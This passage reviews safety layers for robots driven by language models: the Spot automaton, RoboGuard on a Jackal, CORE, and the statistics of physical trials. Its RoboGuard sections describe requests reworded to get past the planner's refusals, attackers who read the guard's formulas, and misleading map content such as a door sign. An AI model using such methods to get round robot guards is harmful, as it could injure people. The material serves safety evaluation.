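These trials tested whether the automaton blocks forbidden actions. The planner started without the rules, so it often proposed actions that broke them. In the book delivery, for example, the automaton blocked proposed actions four times. For the hot-dog robots, by contrast, nobody reported whether the safety layer ever changed a command on the real arms.

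The number of runs is less clear, because two tasks, each run twice at ten different numbers of rules, would make 40 runs per system, and no whole number of safe runs out of 40 gives 34%. The second run of each task also added little information about the language model, because the researchers set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. More recently, *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) reported 20 physical trials for each of four LTL instructions on a UR5e arm.

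### What the trials on Spot left out

Yang and colleagues state that they assumed no translation errors or mechanical failures because they wanted to test planning under complex rules. The robot experiments therefore did not test translation, the part that had failed in simulation. The researchers also gave every system the states of the objects and ready-made skills, such as walking to a place or picking something up.

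The demonstration also took the specification as given. Experts wrote the rules and checked the formulas, but few of the rules concern harm. Besides the errands, the list for the book delivery includes "never pick up phone" and "never put book in mailbox". Such rules reasonably test whether a system can follow instructions. A safety rate of 100% here means that Spot broke none of them, and it provides no evidence about injuries or damage.

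The experimenters supplied the labels. In the published run, the planner had Spot touch the coffee machine, although "switch on" was a separate action on its list. The monitor then allowed Spot to pick up the book, so it must have treated the machine as on. The paper describes no sensor that could have detected that the machine was still off, and it leaves neural networks that recognise such facts to future work. *SafeManip* (2026), which uses temporal logic to check simulated robot arms, concludes that anyone who deploys such a monitor has to measure how much perception errors reduce its reliability.

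The motion model held because the monitor could predict Spot's route from the scanned map. If a person had blocked the usual route and Spot had detoured through the hallway, the monitor's count of hallway visits could have been wrong. Timing hardly mattered because none of the published rules has a deadline and Spot could wait for the language model's next answer. The demonstration explicitly assumed that Spot would execute its actions correctly.

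Most of what these trials tested could therefore have been tested in simulation. Running them on hardware added evidence that Spot's skills were good enough to carry out long plans the automaton had approved.

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined in simulation how plans can go wrong when a robot carries them out. In one set of tasks, the robot had to move a lit candle without bringing it near anything flammable. A plan such as "pick up the candle, put it on the counter" can look safe even though the route passes a towel. In 100 runs of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced none that was both safe and successful.

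Zhan and colleagues then added a simple shield that put out the candle whenever a flammable object came into view nearby. It made some runs safe but failed in most of the candle tasks. The flammable object was often outside the camera's view, and the shield did nothing about other hazards, such as collisions with open doors. Spot's monitor checks the places along a route, but it would also miss the towel when it was out of view, unless somebody had put it on the map.

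### Tests with newer language models

Yang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the results for the two comparison systems come from a language model that is more than three years old. Zhan and colleagues repeated both the translation and the planning with newer models in the same simulator.

Translating rules into formulas is still unreliable for some kinds of rule. GPT-5.5 produced a formula logically equivalent to the experts' version for 71% of the rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 76%. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a formula that is stricter than intended also counts as wrong.

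Four models from 2025 correctly translated rules about order, such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off", 95% to 99% of the time. For rules about forbidden states, they were right 37% to 79% of the time, and they had most trouble with prohibitions that apply only under some condition, such as "when the stove is on, keep paper away from it". Most of Spot's ten rules concern order and none is a conditional prohibition, so newer models would probably translate them well. But many household hazards depend on conditions like the stove being on.

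Planning has improved too, though the figures are hard to compare. With the rules in plain English, 94% of DeepSeek V3.1's plans were safe, compared with 83% when it didn't see the rules. The figures were 91% and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 72% and 68% for GPT-5. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, 30% to 38% of GPT-4's plans were safe without the rules, because the rules there conflicted with the obvious plan much more often. A fair comparison would require repeating the Spot tasks with a current model.

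Smaller models still have serious difficulty following safety constraints. In *SPOC* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored only 24% for compliance with constraints it was explicitly given. *SafeMind* (2025) reports that language-model agents struggle most with constraints involving time and that a check just before each action helps most, which supports the design of Spot's monitor.

Zhan and colleagues also found evidence that formal checking works better than checking by another language model. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged finished runs, it missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. Feedback from the formal checker improved the safety of later attempts by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for feedback from the language model. In a small physical demonstration, a Franka arm had to heat food in a microwave that already contained a metal can. The formal checker had approved a plan that removed the can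 first and rejected one that left it inside, and the arm carried out both plans.

### Hazards without a rule

A better translator would not help with a hazard that nobody has described. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) make this objection to temporal-logic checkers in general, and also criticise Yang and colleagues' system for not first checking whether the user's command is safe. In the book delivery, for example, none of the ten rules would have stopped Spot from picking up the book if somebody had left a cup of hot coffee on it.

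Language models can recognise some of these hazards without a rule, but not reliably. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) gave nine models complete descriptions of simulated homes that each had about 12 potential hazards, such as a metal spoon in a microwave. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 78% of the tasks safely, and the others each completed less than 65% safely.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested newer models on a simulated arm. The instructions were harmless in themselves, but something in the scene made them dangerous, such as bleach that the robot was about to pour into acid. When controlling the arm, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol acted unsafely in at most 10% of runs, while three models with downloadable weights did so in 80% to 90%. In more than half of the unsafe closed-loop runs across all six models, the model warned of the hazard before acting.

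An automaton with the right rules could have blocked many of these actions. Alt scored the runs on the simulated arm by writing a formal test for each task to detect when the scene becomes unsafe, which is close to what a shield would need. But Alt had designed the hazards and labelled the simulated liquids, for example as "bleach". In an ordinary kitchen, somebody would have to anticipate the hazard, and the robot would have to recognise the bleach.

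## A wheeled robot refusing harmful instructions

Experts checked every formula that Spot followed, which is possible only if somebody knows the robot's surroundings in advance. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University built RoboGuard, in which a language model writes the formulas while the robot is running. Their paper, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, first appeared in March 2025, and IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters accepted it in February 2026. They used a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot.

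RoboGuard mainly guards against a user who wants the robot to do harm, whereas Spot's monitor guarded against a planner that fails to follow its rules. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some users find wordings that get past the refusal. If the model controls a robot, it can then produce a plan to injure somebody.

### How a language model writes the formulas

Before the robot starts, the designer supplies a few general rules and a description of its abilities. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. None of them refers to a particular room or object, so an automaton cannot check them directly.

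The missing details come from the robot's map, a graph of regions and objects. The graph links two regions if the robot can drive from one to the other, and links an object to a region if the robot can reach the object from there. Each proposition is one of the robot's actions applied to something on the map. If the robot can only drive to places and the map contains two regions, the propositions are goto(region 1) and goto(region 2).

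A language model then reasons step by step to translate each general rule into an LTL formula for the current map. This rule writer and the planner were both GPT-4o, but the rule writer never receives the user's request, so a malicious user cannot use the request to weaken a rule.

Suppose the map shows a corridor, a desk, a person and a chemical store. The rule writer might produce

G ¬goto(person) ∧ G ¬goto(chemical store).

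Nobody has told the system that a chemical store is hazardous. The rule writer has to infer that from the name on the map.

### How the automaton checks a plan

As with Spot's rules, a program combines the formulas into one automaton, then runs the planner's whole plan through it one action at a time.

| Action in the plan | State of the automaton afterwards |
|---|---|
| Go to the corridor | Compliant |
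| Go to the chemical store | Violated |
| Go back to the corridor | Violated |

A violation is permanent, so the program only needs to check the state after the last action. If that state is accepting, the robot receives the plan. Otherwise, the program returns a plan that satisfies the safety formula.

Like Spot's monitor, RoboGuard does not solve a safety game. It assumes that a command to go to the corridor takes the robot there and nowhere else.

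### What the theorem guarantees

RoboGuard's theorem states that the plan RoboGuard passes on always satisfies the generated formula, whatever the planner proposed, but not that the formula is right. The 2025 version of the paper, which presents the result as a remark, makes the guarantee depend on the formula matching the designer's understanding of safety in that situation.

Usually a person writes or checks a shield's specification before the robot moves, but here a language model writes it during the run and nobody reviews it. If the model leaves out the chemical store, a plan to drive there satisfies the formula and does not contradict the theorem.

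An experiment in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* shows how much depends on writing the formulas well. On simulated maps of an office building, 4.3% of the harmful requests got past the complete system. The rate rose to 12.8% when the rule writer produced formulas without reasoning first, and to 25.7% when the researchers also increased the randomness of the model's answers. The automaton enforced the formulas equally strictly each time, so the extra failures came from worse formulas.

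### Results on simulated maps

For the main evaluation, the researchers wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. They tried all 70 requests in three types of environment: a university laboratory, a floor of an office building and the grounds of an office park. This made 210 trials for each kind of attack. The maps came from real places, and the researchers varied them by adding and removing regions and objects.

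Without RoboGuard, the planner refused nearly all the harmful requests when asked directly. When the requests were designed to get past its refusals, it produced an unsafe plan in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or about five plans in 210, and still accepted all the safe tasks.

The rate rose when the attacker knew more about the guard. It was 2.5% when the attacker could only observe the guarded robot's responses, 3.8% when the attacker could also read the generated formulas, and 5.2% when the attacker could see both the formulas and the map. An attacker who can read the formulas can look for hazards they don't cover.

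### Wrong formulas in later tests

In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same 70 harmful tasks. Four unsafe plans (5.7%) got past RoboGuard, and seven did when the attacker could see its internal decisions. The researchers traced every harmful plan that got past to an incorrect formula.

In one of their kitchen scenes, the danger was an oven left on with its door open. The rule writer produced

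G ¬switchoff(oven),

or "never switch off the oven", which is the reverse of what safety required. The automaton enforced this formula correctly and approved the dangerous plan.

In another scene, the harmful request was to move a carbon monoxide detector away from its power outlet. The formula prohibited switching the detector off but not removing it, and required it to end up on a closet shelf, as the attacker wanted. This is surprising because the rule writer never receives the request in the original design. Either the rule writer chose the shelf from the map alone, or the repeat test did not withhold the request from it.

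Taheri and colleagues also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless errands with one harmful step. The correct response to these was to complete the errands and omit the harmful step. RoboGuard let nine harmful plans through. It handled only 16 instructions correctly because it accepts or rejects a plan as a whole. The original 70 requests contain no harmless errands to complete, so a guard that refuses them all gets a perfect score.

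These researchers were promoting a competing method, which let no harmful plan through in either test. The same caution applies to Obi and colleagues, who compared RoboGuard with their own safety gate. In their tests, RoboGuard accepted 39 of 100 unsafe commands but only 62 of 83 safe ones. It also accepted 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator. Many of those hazards arose from missing information, as when an instruction to bring somebody a bottle didn't say what was in it. Such a command contains no forbidden place or action, so there is little to base a rule on.

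*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing guards without proposing a new one. In a household simulator with GPT-4o as the planner, harmful requests led to harm in 48% of episodes without a guard and 24% with RoboGuard. But RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the episodes, so blocking and replanning can account for at most 18 of the 24 percentage points. The rest of the drop must have another cause, such as random variation in the planner's answers.

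All three comparisons suggest that the original 2.3% is too optimistic for other kinds of robot. One likely reason is that the Jackal mostly drives around and looks at things, whereas a household robot can also open, heat, pour and carry them, so the rule writer has to anticipate many more ways of causing harm.

### Trials on the Jackal

In the physical trials, the Jackal carried a depth camera and lidar, and its own software extended the map as it drove. The planner revised its plan as the map grew, and RoboGuard checked each new plan. The researchers used five versions of each of the seven harmful tasks, 35 in all, and ten safe tasks.

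| Requests | Plans accepted without RoboGuard | Plans accepted with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 35 harmful, asked directly | 0% | 0% |
| 35 harmful, designed to get past refusals | 100% | 0% |
| 10 safe | 100% | 100% |

The first row provides no evidence about RoboGuard because the planner refused those requests itself. In the second row, the planner accepted every request, so RoboGuard had to intervene each time, and it did.

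RoboGuard did better on the robot than in simulation. According to the researchers, the real surroundings produced large, cluttered maps, but they could make the simulated scenes progressively harder. The hardware trials were the easier test. Thirty-five trials may also be too few to distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 2.3%.

This reverses the usual expectation that a method will do worse outside the simulator. RoboGuard takes a map and a plan as text, so a real corridor and a simulated one with the same description are identical inputs. The hard part is interpreting the description, and experimenters can put as many confusing combinations of rooms and objects in a simulated map as they like.

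The physical trials added a test of labelling with the robot's own sensors. The Jackal had to detect people and objects itself, whereas the experimenters had given Spot's monitor the facts it used.

Malicious requests are a lenient test of that labelling, however, because the planner and RoboGuard use the same map. If the mapping software misses a person, RoboGuard cannot forbid the robot to approach them, but the planner cannot target them either. A robot on a harmless errand could still be sent to the part of the corridor where that person is standing, and the formula would allow it. The 35 harmful requests did not test for such accidents, and the ten safe tasks measured whether RoboGuard interfered with useful work.

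### A person enters the map

In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no person at first, so the planner began by exploring, which RoboGuard permitted. As soon as the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a formula that forbade driving toward them, and no collision occurred.

A fixed list of rules about known objects could not have done this. RoboGuard forms its propositions from the map, so goto(person) did not exist when the run began. The same flexibility helped with the safe task of finding somewhere for the user to sit. RoboGuard updated its formulas as the robot explored more of the building, and they did not block the search.

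The example also shows that protection starts only after the mapping software has detected the person and the rule writer has produced a new formula. Until then, the old formula applies, and it cannot refer to the person. Each check takes one query and about 4,300 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. The researchers consider this low enough to run checks during operation.

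In the household simulator, Wang and colleagues found that RoboGuard's own processing took about 7.6 seconds per task. This delay matters more when someone is walking toward the robot, because a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than 10 metres in that time. The delay need not cause harm if the robot waits for each check, but a robot that keeps driving would be following a plan approved before the person appeared.

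*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that RoboGuard filters plans before execution but does not govern the robot continuously or help it recover. On the Jackal, RoboGuard did check every revised plan. But its automaton cannot control the path or speed of a movement it has already approved, so other software has to stop the robot if somebody steps out from behind a door.

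### Maps and moving bodies

The researchers name two main limitations. RoboGuard requires an accurate, up-to-date map, but robot perception is often noisy, and an attacker can deceive the sensors. A badly corrupted map would lead to wrong formulas. An attacker who cannot reach the rule writer through the user's request might still reach it through the map, for example with a misleading sign on a door.

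The other limitation is that LTL may be unsuitable where continuous dynamics matter for safety. For example, the formula G ¬goto(person) prohibits a destination but contains no speeds or distances, so it cannot require the robot to slow down near the person or leave enough room to brake. The researchers point out that a designer could keep RoboGuard's two-stage structure and use a different formal language.

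The same five researchers and a sixth, David Snyder, next built a similar system called CORE, described in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026). CORE uses a control barrier function instead of LTL formulas, and the robot gets no map in advance. A vision-language model takes images from the robot's camera and lists the areas to avoid, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. Other software locates these areas in the image and marks them on a grid of 20-centimetre cells. The barrier function then keeps the robot out of the marked areas.

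In half of CORE's test tasks, the controller tried to drive the robot into an unsafe area, and in the other half CORE had to let the robot continue. CORE succeeded in 57 of 60 simulated trials (95%) but only 26 of 30 trials on a Spot robot (87%). In one of the four failures on Spot, the model made a rule that was too strict and blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system missed a hazard or got its location wrong. The barrier function caused none of these failures.

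Errors in measuring distance affect the two systems differently. RoboGuard uses a finished map, so these errors matter only if they change what the map contains. CORE has to identify which patch of floor is dangerous, and an error of half a metre can put the boundary on the wrong side of the sign. Spot's depth camera produced sparse, noisy measurements, so Ravichandran and colleagues had to supplement them with a neural network that estimates depth from ordinary images.

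CORE also failed in 3.3% of simulated trials because the model recognised a hazard too late to keep the robot out of it. In a separate test, the model took about 4.1 seconds per image. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel about two metres in that time.

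## How many trials were run and what the counts support

The table compares the physical trials from the last five sections. "Not stated" means that the paper gives no figure.

| Robot | Safety layer | Physical runs with it | Length of a run | Comparison without it | Violations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco and Baxter arms (Li and colleagues) | Automaton and barrier functions | Not stated, one shown | Not stated | None reported | Not stated | Not stated |
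| Surgical arm (Ji and colleagues) | Smaller steps near the target | 60 attempts at points on foam, 2 circles against a rod, others not stated | About 100 seconds in the rod test | Yes, in free space and on foam | No safety rule to violate | Not stated |
| F1/10 car (Ivanov and colleagues) | None, but a safety proof for 7 of 12 controllers | 240, all without a shield | 7 seconds | Not applicable | 55 runs hit a wall | Not applicable |
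| Spot (Yang and colleagues) | Automaton with expert-checked rules | Total not stated, about 40 from the design | 17 actions in the published run | Two other systems, safe in 34% and 55% of runs | 0 | 4 in the published run, total not stated |
| Jackal (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*) | Automaton with formulas from a language model | 80: 35 harmful requests asked directly, 35 worded to get past refusals, 10 safe tasks | Not stated | Same requests, with all 35 reworded ones accepted | 0 | In 35 runs |

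A total of 40 runs is a reasonable working figure for the Spot comparison because it fits five of the six published rates. For example, 39 successes in 40 runs is 97.5%, which rounds to the published 98%. The exception is the 34% published for one of the comparison systems.

Such gaps are common in robotics. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain that papers often give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. They ask researchers to define success in advance, give counts for each condition, say whether all runs took place in one session, and describe the failures. Of the five papers, the racing-car paper best meets these standards, although its car had no shield.

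### From clean runs to a failure rate

A record without violations does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Suppose a robot breaks its safety rule with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

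(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a set of trials with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | A single filmed demonstration |
| 10 | 26% | A racing-car controller that never crashed in the covered corridor |
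| 35 | 8.2% | The Jackal's reworded harmful requests |
| 40 | 7.2% | Spot, if it made 40 runs |
| 100 | 3.0% | The force measurements with SARA shield |

The Jackal's perfect record is therefore compatible with a guard that lets through one harmful request in twelve. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* lists the result as "0 ± 0%", which looks much more certain, but the number after the ± is a standard deviation, which is always zero when every trial ends the same way.

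Common formulas for confidence intervals have a similar weakness because they assume large samples. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AnyRank* that robotics papers usually summarise 20 to 30 hardware runs, too few for these formulas to be reliable. The bound above is exact for any number of runs. A Bayesian calculation of the kind Kress-Gazit and colleagues illustrate gives almost the same answer for 35 clean runs, 8.0%, if it starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

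In simulation, 2.3% of the reworded requests got past the Jackal's guard. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 35 trials on the robot would be 0.977³⁵, or about 44%. At 5.2%, the simulated rate for an attacker who could see the guard's formulas and map, the chance would be 15%. The absence of failures in the robot trials is therefore no reason to think the guard works better on the robot than in simulation.

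### One failure in a thousand runs

A team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. If one run fails, the total rises to about 4,700. At ten minutes per run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours. Even with a failure rate of one in a thousand, a household robot that does ten tasks a day would still break a safety rule about every 100 days.

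Industrial safety standards limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation. Yang and colleagues refer to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic control systems, but say that meeting it was beyond the scope of their work. The second-lowest level in IEC 61508, SIL 2, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours for safety functions in continuous use. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, uses the related scale in ISO 13849. Performance level d, a common requirement for robots on that scale, has the same upper limit.

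For continuous operation, the upper bound after T hours without a failure is about 3/T failures per hour. Demonstrating a rate below one failure per million hours by trial alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation. All 240 runs of the racing car lasted a total of 28 minutes. Evans and colleagues' car drove two laps under its supervisor without crashing, but these took about 80 seconds, so the upper bound is about 135 crashes per hour.

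Engineers calculate these rates from the known failure rates of components rather than by testing a robot for 340 years, and the standards add requirements for design and testing. The hourly limits cover safety functions that stop working, such as a relay that fails to cut the power, but not a shield that works perfectly while enforcing the wrong formula. The comparison shows how far apart the scales are, but a shield could meet the hourly limit and still be unsafe.

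### Runs that resemble one another

The bounds above are too optimistic if the runs are not independent. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, state the usual assumption that each trial starts from a situation drawn independently at random from one fixed distribution. A robot that repeats two errands in the same room does not satisfy this assumption.

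If the repeat runs on Spot added nothing because the language model ran at temperature zero, there were only 20 distinct runs, and the upper bound rises from 7.2% to 14%. Those 20 runs also shared two tasks and one map. In the extreme case where each task counts as a single observation, the bound is 78%.

The Jackal's 35 reworded requests came from seven harmful tasks, with five versions of each. Statisticians allow for such groups by calculating an effective number of runs:

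effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With ρ = 0, all 35 trials count. With ρ = 1, only seven do, and the upper bound is 35%. With ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 12 and the bound is 23%.

Nobody has published the value of ρ for these trials, but some of the requests were very similar. In the full list used for the simulated tests, one sentence about knocking a shelf onto a person appears twice. The program that reworded the requests probably added some variety.

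Repeated runs in one room also provide little evidence about how a robot will perform in another. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the laboratory was reorganised, they repeated the test from the same starting positions, and the policy failed all eight times. If the success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. More runs before the reorganisation would have made the 65% estimate more precise, but no better at predicting performance afterwards.

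### Runs in which the shield intervened

Runs in which the policy never proposes an unsafe action can show whether the shield interferes with useful work, but they should not count toward the bound on its failures.

None of the 80 guarded runs on the Jackal had a violation, but the guard had something to block in only 35 of them. The upper bound on the violation rate should be based on those 35 runs. Using all 80 would give 3.7%, less than half the correct figure.

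The number of useful runs is harder to establish for Spot. The system with the rules in its prompt broke at least one rule in 66% of its runs. The planner behind the automaton started without the rules, so the automaton probably had to intervene at least as often. If it intervened in 26 of 40 runs, the bound is 11%, without allowing for repeats. For the hot-dog robots, the number of useful runs is unknown and could be zero.

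Researchers can make every run test the shield by pairing it with a deliberately bad policy, as Kim and colleagues did in simulation when they switched off the policy's lidar. But a bad policy may make different mistakes from a good one. Runs in which the shield stops a robot without lidar from driving into walls may rarely include the subtler errors of a trained policy, such as cutting a corner too closely.

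### With and without a shield

Suppose a robot breaks a rule in two of ten runs without a shield and in none of ten with it. That looks like an improvement, but it is not good evidence of one. If the shield made no difference, the probability that both violations would fall among the ten unshielded runs is

10/20 × 9/19 = 0.24.

If a robot breaks a safety rule in two of ten runs without a shield and in none of ten runs with one, the counts are only weak evidence that the shield works. If the shield had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance 47% of the time. With ten runs in each group and no violations with the shield, the unshielded robot would have to break the rule in at least five runs for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

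Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded collisions separately from success on a task where two robot arms flip and serve a pancake. One policy collided in none of 18 runs and another in 2 of 17. If the two were equally safe, both collisions would still occur under the second policy 23% of the time, so these counts are only weak evidence that the first is safer. A third policy had no collisions in 23 runs but served the pancake in only four of them, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean unsafe behaviour.

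A pair of single runs is even weaker evidence. An F1/10 car hit an obstacle without a shield and avoided it with one. Given that exactly one of the two runs ended in a crash, a shield that did nothing would have produced that result half the time. Video of such a pair can illustrate how a shield works, but evidence that it works has to come from repeated runs.

The Jackal's comparison is much stronger. Without the guard, the planner accepted all 35 reworded requests, and with it none got through. Even if each of the seven tasks counts only once, the probability that all seven violations would fall on the unguarded side by chance is 1 in 3,432. These trials are convincing evidence that the guard helps, because an effect this large shows up in a few runs. They still leave the guard's failure rate uncertain by several percentage points, since establishing a low failure rate takes many runs however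 large the effect.

### When to stop testing

Because a large effect shows up so quickly, fixing the number of trials in advance can use more trials than necessary. Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test, which checks the results after each pair of trials and stops once the evidence is strong enough. They tried it on robots with 50 recorded trials per policy. One policy for folding a towel succeeded 56% of the time and another 92%, and the test needed 19 to 23 trials of each to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number of trials it allowed. Two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of their trials, and 100 trials of each were not enough to decide between them.

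If a team using an ordinary significance test checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look significant, it will find nonexistent differences more often than the test's stated error rate. Adding trials after an inconclusive result causes the same problem.

Flexible stopping can also produce a clean record. A team that restarts its count after every violation, and continues until it gets 35 clean runs in a row, will eventually have that streak to publish at any failure rate below 100%. At a rate of 8.2%, this takes about 230 runs on average. There is no sign that any of these teams did this, but readers can rule it out only if researchers publish every run, including those before the last repair.

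Comparing many controllers further raises the risk of false findings. The twelve racing-car controllers form 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about three false differences on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 66 comparisons. With ten runs per controller, the difference between a controller that never crashed and another controller would then be significant only if the other crashed at least eight times.

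Badithela and colleagues designed a method for ranking several policies that, in their experiments, needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing rigorous methods. It assigns more trials to pairs of policies that are hard to tell apart and limits the probability of any mistake in the whole ranking. Simulation results can guide which policies to test first, and if they are misleading, the method becomes less efficient but keeps its guarantee. A team could use it to compare several shields, provided the trials varied enough to represent the conditions of use.

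### What a proof can replace

Supporters of shielding can reply that a formal guarantee does not depend on the number of trials. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shielding as a method that "ensures provable safety", and if a proof covers every possible sequence of actions, three thousand runs cannot strengthen it.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that, within its model, a car in a single lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip. The proof allows reaction time and braking force to vary. No number of test drives could establish this, because every test ends after a finite distance.

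While preparing their proof, Prebet and colleagues found inconsistencies between the written specification of the driving problem and the simulator meant to implement it. When they tried to correct these, they found numerous counterexamples that pointed to further faults in the simulator. Such mismatches can certainly also occur between a specification and a real road.

The seven racing car controllers with a completed proof still crashed in 29 of their 140 runs in the real corridor.

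A proof still makes testing easier, because it limits what can go wrong. If a violation requires at least one of the five assumptions to fail, then

P(violation) ≤ P(specification fails) + P(labelling fails) + P(motion model fails) + P(timing fails) + P(execution fails),

where each term is a probability per run. A team can then test the assumptions separately, often without complete runs. It can check the labelling on thousands of recorded images, and the timing from the shield's own log. Thumm and Althoff's shield, which runs 250 times a second, would produce 900,000 timing records an hour.

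To keep the total probability of failure no higher than one in a thousand, each of the five assumptions could have at most a one in 5,000 chance of failing. Showing this with 99% confidence for each assumption, and so at least 95% for all five together, takes about 23,000 failure-free tests per assumption, each placing the same demands on the assumption as a whole run. Automatic tests can reach such numbers for timing and perhaps for labelling. For the specification, people have to judge whether the rules cover what matters, because logs don't record harms that nobody thought to define.

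### Checking recordings against the rules

Researchers can also learn more from each run by recording it and measuring how close the robot came to breaking a rule. Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose using signal temporal logic for this. Like the language of the hot-dog recipe, it gives every run a robustness score, which is negative for a violation, but it can also express time limits, such as "within 10 seconds". Two robots with 35 clean runs each have the same upper bound, but their scores differ if one always stayed half a metre from people and the other once came within a centimetre.

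One of their examples also shows how a good score can mislead. A robot arm had to push a bowl without touching the table, and the rule was

G (contact > 100 → height > 0.25).

The contact sensor reads about 20 when the arm touches nothing and more than 500 when it touches something. If the arm misses the bowl completely, the rule's "if" condition is never true, so the run satisfies the rule with a score of about 80. Runs in which the arm touched the bowl scored close to zero, so the policy that missed most often had the most high scores. A report should count runs that miss the bowl separately, just as it should for runs in which a shield never has to intervene.

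In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) built an evaluation procedure around such scores. Regulators write the rules and check recordings without access to the robot's software. The researchers tested the procedure on 100 simulated runs of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. One rule required the robot to move away within 50 time steps whenever it came within half a metre of an obstacle. At first, 45 of the 100 runs satisfied this rule. After the developers changed the rewards and trained the policy further, 67 runs satisfied it.

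The robot followed that rule more often after retraining, but its worst score was −0.23 both before and after, so its worst violation was just as severe. The worst run may matter most for safety, and a success rate alone would not show how severe it was.

Sanano and colleagues also ran the original and retrained policies on a real TurtleBot3 in an enclosure 2.5 metres square. The original policy often failed to reach its goal and the retrained one reached it, but they don't report the number of runs or any scores. They acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable for rules that the recorded runs rarely or never tested.

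A recording that uses the same labels as the shield will repeat any mistakes in those labels, so checking the recording won't reveal them. For example, Spot's recorded propositions would show the coffee machine as on even if Spot's touch had not switched it on. To detect that error, the experimenters would need a separate measurement, such as a power meter on the machine's plug.

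## Grid cells, delays and safety margins

A shield's safety proof covers a finite model, but a robot moves through continuous space. The proof applies to the robot only if the model contains every movement the robot can make.

### Matching every movement

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, define exactly what the model has to contain. Let F(x, u) be the set of states the robot can reach in one time step from state x under command u. Let Q(x) be the cell that contains x, or several cells if the sensors could report any of them. Let M(c, u) be the set of cells that the model lists as possible results of command u in cell c. Q is a feedback refinement relation if two conditions hold for every state x, every cell c in Q(x) and every command u that the model permits in c:

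1. The robot can carry out u in state x.
2. Q(F(x, u)) ⊆ M(c, u).

The second condition means that whichever cell the robot ends up in, the model must have listed it as a possible result. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) uses a simpler version in which every state belongs to exactly one cell.

If the relation holds and the designer counts a cell as safe only when every point in it is safe, any controller that keeps the model safe also keeps the robot safe. The controller needs only the current cell as input. Under the older relations that Reissig and colleagues criticise, it may need the robot's exact state, which sensors cannot supply.

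Conversely, they prove that if the relation fails, at least one controller that works with the model either cannot run on the robot or makes it do something the model excludes. A shield has to work with any policy, so a single missing transition can undermine its guarantee.

The relation compares the robot with the model only at the end of each time step. A robot that drives at 1 m/s and checks its position every half second covers 50 centimetres between checks, enough to cross a corner of a forbidden cell. Designers can allow for this by making the specification stricter.

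### How a coarse grid breaks the match

In the first section's model of the wet floor, "stop" kept the robot in its cell if the cell was dry. Suppose the cells are 0.5 metres wide and the robot drives at 1 m/s, reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 0.2 metres before the brakes act and 0.5 metres while braking. If the command comes just after the robot enters a cell, it stops in the next one, and if the command comes just before it leaves, it stops two cells further on. Neither outcome is in the model.

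Adding the missing results makes the model useless, because the backward calculation then marks every cell as dangerous. The grid records neither speed nor heading, so the model has to allow a slide of up to two cells in any direction after every "stop", even if the real robot is standing still. The opponent in the safety game can use these slides to push the robot across the room until it hits a wall.

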